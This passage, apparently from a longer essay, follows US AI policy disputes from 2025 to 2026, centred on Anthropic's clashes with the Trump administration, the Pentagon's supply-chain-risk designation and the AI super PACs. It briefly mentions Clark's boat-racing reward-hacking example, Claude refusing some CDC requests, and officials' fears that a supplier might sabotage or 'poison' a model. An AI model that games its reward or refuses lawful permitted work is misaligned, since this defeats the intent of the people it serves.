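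Vance also made the charge of regulatory capture. He told the other leaders that companies that already had an advantage in the market were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. As an example of the harm, he said smaller firms faced "endless legal compliance costs" under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Andreessen had made much the same argument in 2023, and it is fair to ask who would benefit from any regulation.

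In the same speech Vance complained about image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man, and promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias". This was separate from the complaint that companies were seeking protection from competitors, which a company can do without having any politics. By October, Anthropic was facing both complaints.

### New names for the safety institutes

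Britain and the United States had each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the 2023 summit to test frontier models and study their dangers. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

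Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had concentrated on security from the start. Later that month Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The government therefore still recognised the possibility of losing control of AI, which safety advocates feared most, after the institute's name changed. AI ethics scholars had more reason to complain, because the government had just ruled out their subject.

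The American change went further. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute's agreements with companies were voluntary, so it had never limited them.

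CAISI continued to test models under voluntary agreements. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that leaves out loss of control. He also gave it work that a safety institute would not normally do, including comparing American models with adversaries' models and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American companies. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie nevertheless presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

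MacKenzie's reading has held up fairly well on testing. By the spring of 2026, CAISI was making new agreements with developers to test for national security risks, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The White House was by then considering requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models, because previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about hacking. This requirement would be stricter than SB 1047, even though the administration had dropped the word "safety." Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared the idea to the government's review of new drugs.

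### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The text quoted in Hung (2026) barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The ban also covered AI systems and "automated decision systems", so it would have applied to state rules on hiring software and deepfakes as well as laws on catastrophic risks.

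The Senate could pass the package with a simple majority, but only if each provision was closely enough related to the budget. Ted Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted certain broadband funds would have to pause their AI laws, and the Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that $500 million was at stake. The condition made the moratorium much weaker than the House's version, since a state could keep its laws by turning down the money.

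Supporters argued that companies could not cope with different rules in every state. Sam Altman had told Cruz at a hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that this was a real problem. In a *New York Times* article in June, he called the motives behind the moratorium "understandable" but the moratorium itself "far too blunt an instrument", as The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. He objected that Congress would stop the states from acting without replacing their laws. He also thought ten years was far too long for a technology that might change the world in two, writing that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to Fortune (2025).

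Anthropic was one of hundreds of opponents of the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general, legislators from all 50 states and 17 Republican governors also objected, as did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Megan Garcia, who blames an AI chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to senators that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

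Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was the decisive opponent. She first agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. But the exemptions would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics feared that almost any law might fail that test. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole provision. After four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

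The moratorium was less unpopular among senators than the vote count suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and he claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had stuck to it. Hours before the vote, the moratorium had looked like it might survive. Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" for the defeat. In Brown and O'Brien's account, he did not blame Anthropic, effective altruists or any of the Republican governors.

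### Clark's essay and the replies to it

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given to AI specialists in Berkeley. He recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, people have turned on the light and found "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

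Clark used the fairy tale to make the advocates' usual argument that developers do not fully understand the systems they train. His example came from a 2016 blog post he and Amodei wrote at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in the middle of the course, crashing and catching fire as it went, because this scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought a chatbot trained to seem helpful could go wrong in the same way. He added that AI was starting to write parts of its successors but was not yet improving itself unaided.

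Clark asked for very little regulation. He wanted companies to listen to unions, religious leaders and the general public, and people to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not mention licences or limits on who could train a model. A suspicious reader could still point to his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which sounds as if he expected fear to help him.

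David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about their lost influence. He also accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. A month later, Sacks was using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

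Krishnan was right that a California law can have the effect of a national one. But "sneak" is a strange word for SB 53, which Wiener had taken through the legislature in public.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law's disclosures to labels on food and medicine, and warned that without modest rules AI might face the sort of "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had hurt nuclear power.

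Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and prominent Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Sacks responded by calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Hoffman's support probably did little to help Anthropic with the White House, where it looked like proof that the company sided with Trump's opponents.

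Amodei (2025) was more conciliatory in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, published on 21 October. He quoted Vance approvingly and listed the company's work for the government, including a two-year defence agreement worth $200 million. He presented the moratorium as a "single proposed amendment" on which Anthropic had disagreed with the administration. He also denied that Anthropic's models were unusually biased. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* connected this denial to Sacks's accusation that the company made "woke AI". Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by saying that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

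### A test of the capture charge

Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had left out the accusation of fear-mongering. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Their writing about the boat supports his judgment, since it began more than four years before they had an AI company of their own to protect. But a company can believe all of its own warnings and still profit from the laws they lead to. A better test is who has to comply with those laws, and at what cost.

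Large firms gain from regulation when the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, test its models and file reports, and that this costs $2 million a year whatever the developer's size. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends 20%. The large company might be willing to pay $2 million to be rid of a competitor, and its executives could support the law for that reason even if everything they said about safety were true.

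SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold exempts the startup from writing the safety plan, while the large company still has to write one. If the startup grows to the threshold, the same $2 million will be 0.4% of its revenue, which is unlikely to put anyone off. The threshold removes most of the advantage that fixed costs would otherwise give large firms, so Anthropic had little reason to propose it if it wanted to crush startups.

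Amodei slightly overstated the exemption in SB 53. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations still has some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. But few startups can afford a training run that large, and those that can could also afford the paperwork. The exemption also depends on a company's revenue, not on how much it is worth. Investors valued Ilya Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion in 2025, but it had no products on sale, so it would have been exempt from most of the law. This gap in the law helps one of Anthropic's potential rivals.

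SB 53 fully covered only Anthropic and a few competitors, most of them richer. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $7 billion when Amodei wrote his statement, while Alphabet, Google's parent, had taken in $350 billion the year before. Relative to revenue, any fixed cost was therefore about fifty times as large for Anthropic as for Alphabet. If the bill had been designed to favour incumbents, Google should have supported it most strongly, but Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

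SB 1047, which Anthropic had partly endorsed the year before, supports Sacks's argument better than SB 53 does. Its $100 million threshold also spared nearly all startups, but its liability rules, which have no equivalent in SB 53, might have discouraged Meta from giving models away. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it would have gained from competing with fewer free ones.

Two other arguments could rescue the charge. The first is that SB 53 helps a company that markets itself as the safe choice, because official reports make safety more visible to customers. Anthropic probably benefits from this, but its rivals can get the same benefit by being safer, so the law does not shut them out. The second is that a mild law may lead to harsher ones, in California or in states that have no thresholds. A startup that had to follow several different state laws would pay the fixed cost several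 times. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said that inconsistent rules cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Schruers argues well against badly coordinated state laws, but Anthropic did not cause most of them. His association counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most legislatures had finished for the year well before Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the one that Trump's officials criticised most, dates from 2024 and does not concern existential risk. Anthropic was also asking for a single federal standard, which would have reduced the inconsistency between state laws.

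Some safety advocates thought Sacks had missed the real problem with Anthropic. Liron Shapira, a commentator whom Albergotti quotes, agreed that its employees were sincerely worried about AI but called the company hypocritical because it makes building dangerous technology look respectable: "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

### The executive order on state laws

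Republican leaders in the House tried again in November 2025, this time seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but that failed too. On 4 December Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the trip as an attempt to repair strained relations. A week later Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

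A president cannot repeal a state's law, so Trump turned to lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants. Sacks had a formal role at nearly every stage and was to help draft a bill that would permanently override state AI laws.

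Trump justified the order partly by arguing that 50 sets of rules made compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Vance had made this economic argument in Paris, and Sacks had used it against Anthropic. The order had no exception for laws that did not apply to startups. Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers "to disclose or report information", and most of SB 53's requirements are about disclosure.

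The order achieved less than its supporters hoped. The Justice Department had its task force by January 2026, but the Commerce Department had not published its list by May. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one that month, after the Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over the original. The lawsuits probably helped, though the governor had disliked parts of the original law since he signed it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said neither the president nor the commission had that power. No court had settled the question by the end of November.

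### Why Republicans disagreed about preemption

Sacks and Krishnan both came from venture capital, where people had believed since 2023 that big AI companies were using safety concerns to eliminate smaller competitors. Anthropic also gave the White House political reasons to distrust its motives. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and he criticised the administration for being too willing to let China buy advanced chips. Anthropic had also hired former Biden officials, including Benjamin Buchanan, who had helped design the chip controls. Amodei replied that the company hired from both parties, but to an official who already saw the safety movement as an arm of the Democrats, these facts looked like further evidence of that connection. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and said it had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

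Republicans outside the White House had different worries. In their June letter, the Republican governors (2025) praised Trump's bill but warned that the moratorium would undo "all the work states have done" to protect people from the misuse of AI. Many of them had signed AI laws. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the group. According to Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*, she also opposed the attempt to use the defence bill, as did Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida. A news report reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) also names two of the party's populists, Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, as opponents.

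Sacks's charge might have appealed to populists, who also distrust large companies. But populists like Blackburn were suspicious of the social media giants, which wanted fewer state laws. She warned that the moratorium could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported that by May 2026 major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for preemption.

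The Republican governors talked about children, fraud and deepfakes, and their opposition to the moratorium doesn't mean they accepted the case for existential risk. Safety advocates had a minor role in the coalition, which would have fought the moratorium without them. Some of its members did not oppose preemption on principle. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass its own protections before it blocked the states', a position close to Amodei's. When the White House published a plan in March 2026 that included protections for children, she called it a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion, according to the Associated Press article *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

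In its March plan, the White House still held that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then drafted a House bill that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. The draft set the revenue threshold for those developers at $500 million, the same as in SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

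Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, criticized the freeze that December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His bill would give AI companies in Utah much the same duties as SB 53. By then, Trahan had proposed rewriting the House bill so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

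## The Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic in 2026

On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to national security. White House officials had verbally attacked Anthropic in 2025, but the company kept its government contracts then. In 2026 the administration penalised the company as well as insulting it, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the penalties were legal. The dispute was much more about how soldiers and spies may use AI than about whether AI might wipe out humanity.

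### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute, most of it uncontested. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than ordinary customers get. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding to. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force.

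In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance. An agency that lawfully held records on millions of people used to lack the staff to read them all, but a model can. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

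To remove the restrictions from every company's contract, Hegseth ordered in January that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. His memo had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats make sense as bargaining, but it is hard to believe both that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and that the military cannot do without it.

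Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms.

### The posts of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before Hegseth's deadline, Trump posted that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" run by "Leftwing nut jobs" and told all agencies to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out.

Hegseth followed a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and wrote that, "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism,'" it had tried to "strong-arm" the military. He wrote that its true objective was "to seize veto power" over military operations. He said he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could do any business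 with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer that supplied the military from using Claude even for unrelated work such as payroll.

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, an Associated Press report.

### What a supply-chain risk is

Congress worried that enemies might tamper with the military's computers through its suppliers, so it gave the Pentagon the power to exclude risky ones in what is now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. A typical case would be a chip maker controlled by a hostile government that hides a flaw in a radar component. Since few such suppliers would have rights under the US Constitution, the law leaves out the usual chance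 to object before losing government work.

Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the Pentagon more typically applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company.

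On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic under both section 3252 and a 2018 law, section 4713 of title 41. The 2018 law is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

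### Judge Lin's rulings

At a hearing on 24 March, Lin asked the government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, whether Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had "no legal effect at all". Hamilton replied, "Correct." When she asked why Hegseth had written it, Hamilton said "I don't know", according to Law & Crime's *'I find that pretty surprising'*.

The post had worried Anthropic's customers anyway. More than a hundred companies had contacted Anthropic about the sanctions, and law firms were advising defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with it. Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

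Two days after the hearing, Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and Trump's order to the agencies. She called punishing Anthropic for bringing public scrutiny to the dispute "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

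Lin's final ruling on 27 August went mostly the same way. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the sanctions. The government could still win by showing that it would have imposed them anyway. Lin took much of her evidence of motive from the officials' words. She quoted Hegseth on Anthropic's "arrogance", its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and its "Silicon Valley ideology", none of which describes a fault in its software. She took "strong-arm" as a complaint about public pressure rather than hard bargaining, because the private negotiations had been courteous and Anthropic had offered to leave.

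The four-page memo justifying the designation had the same problem. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote it and gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. This is probably stronger evidence than anything in Hegseth's post, because it is part of the government's official explanation.

In the technical part of his memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version, though the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought he was unlikely to have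 written this to a company he believed was a saboteur.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and siding with several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

### The designation that survived

On 3 September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) contrasted this with Lin's decision, but Michael was legally correct. Lin had set aside only the section 3252 designation, and the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm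 to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor for openly enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of terms that let a software company cut off a customer for not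 paying.

The two courts could reach different results on the statutes because the statutes are worded differently. Their disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile, although Lin was also judging the posts and the attempted boycott. The D.C. majority found that Anthropic was removed because it refused the contract terms, not because of its public statements. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin noted that nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

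The timing doesn't show whether the government sanctioned Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms or for criticising them, because Anthropic did both in the same few months. No company refused quietly, so there is no good comparison. The remaining evidence is the officials' explanations. Michael's memo complains about both the press and the contract terms, so the government might have designated Anthropic even if Amodei had said nothing in public. But under the test Lin applied, the government had to prove that it would have.

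The courts also disagreed about how much harm the label had done. The D.C. majority doubted that the label had branded Anthropic as a threat, since the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion. Lin thought the company's growth after her injunction showed little about what the full sanctions would have done. Both points are fair, because Anthropic evidently could survive a designation limited to Pentagon work but never faced a boycott by every company that sells to the military.

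On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still use Claude.

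### The case for the Pentagon

The government's best argument is that the people who decide how a country fights should answer to its voters, and a company's executives do not. Commanders also need to know in advance that a weapon or a program will work, and they can't be sure of that if the supplier keeps a right to refuse some lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their red lines. If that is true, the requirement would be a serious problem in an emergency.

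Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, the incident supports the D.C. Circuit's point that restrictions can be built into the model as well as written into the contract.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the argument about control when it criticised Lin's August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but wrote that it cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty such a veto creates, which can be dangerous even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

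This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and both Lin and Anthropic agreed that it could. The argument also partly supports a designation, because other contractors build Claude into their own products. Hamilton told Lin that a designation lets the Pentagon deal with the risk at once instead of "contract by contract", according to Courthouse News' *Feds say Hegseth tweet about Anthropic was not a final agency action*. The argument does not support a ban on unrelated business, and the government did not defend Hegseth's ban.

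OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. OpenAI says they rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these are nearly the same limits that Hegseth called an attempt to seize a veto. The difference may be who decides whether a use breaks the rules, which OpenAI's description does not specify. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

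Michael was still making the case against Anthropic on television on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. He called the company "definitely" a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

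### "Effective altruism" as an insult and as evidence

Critics had for years called Anthropic a vehicle for effective altruism, at little risk to themselves. Hegseth used the label while announcing a penalty, so it became evidence of his motives. If he had written only that the two sides could not agree on terms, Lin would have had less evidence of retaliation. The label was one piece of evidence among several, and the D.C. majority found no retaliation despite it.

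The label also explains very little about the dispute. Anthropic's founders have ties to effective altruism, but people can oppose mass surveillance or distrust an unreliable weapon without holding a theory about the far future. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, signed another, as did the trade association led by Matt Schruers, who had complained about inconsistent state AI laws. The America First Policy Institute says its brief was the only one on the government's side.

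Extinction risk hardly came up in the case until November, when the institute, an "America First" think tank allied with the president, urged the full court not to rehear it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the institute cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Safety advocates have long used such warnings to argue for government oversight of AI companies, but the institute used them to help the Pentagon keep Anthropic on a blacklist.

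## Super PACs and the 2026 US elections

On 12 February 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. WYSU (2026) reported that the company did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opposing groups. The richest of those groups was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that technology investors and OpenAI's president had funded since the previous summer. Together, the two camps spent roughly $117 million before the congressional elections on 3 November.

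### The networks and their money

Leading the Future's largest donors include Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Ron Conway, who had called Altman's firing a "board coup", and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, also gave money. The network has one arm for each party and wants light federal rules that would override state laws.

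Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, explains that Fairshake built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted strict rules, and gave to friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a major cryptocurrency bill then became law. When Leading the Future launched, *The Washington Post* described the founders' goal as "to quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI might overpower humanity (quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*).

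The network had less money than its opponents feared. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that total seems to have included pledges. Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, had counted $75.1 million in industry contributions by July. The lower figure is consistent with later reports of spending and cash. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, and Stan put its remaining cash at just over $20 million. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI's employees objected.

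Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has a super PAC for each party. Public First wants AI companies to disclose more about safety, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes serious rules. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that, despite their rivalry, both networks accept some guardrails, such as protections for children online. Carson called preemption of state laws "a natural part of our constitutional order" if it came with a comprehensive federal law.

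A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, joined the opposition to Leading the Future in June 2026. Its funders include the left-wing Working Families Party and unions of teachers and university professors, so critics can't easily dismiss it as an AI company's project.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member and former data scientist who was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act. According to Newsday, the act requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks, such as an engineered virus, that could injure more than 50 people. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the reporting duties and reduce the penalties, which brought it closer to California's SB 53.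 Leading the Future then supported the law but kept attacking Bores for having wanted a stronger one.

The attack ads said little about any of this. They focused on Bores's time at Palantir, where he worked until 2019. The company sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people, and Bores said he quit over its work for ICE. In a Manhattan Democratic primary, a connection to ICE hurts a candidate far more than support for a reporting rule for AI companies. The attack was awkward, though, because Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, had co-founded Palantir.

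In June the watchdog group The Midas Project reported that social media accounts linked to Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate, were posing as critics of AI. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", posted memes that promoted violence to stop the technology. Build American AI did not deny the link in its reply, saying only that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. Opponents of AI safety advocates had called them dangerous fanatics since 2023, and a pro-industry group was now apparently fabricating evidence for that claim.

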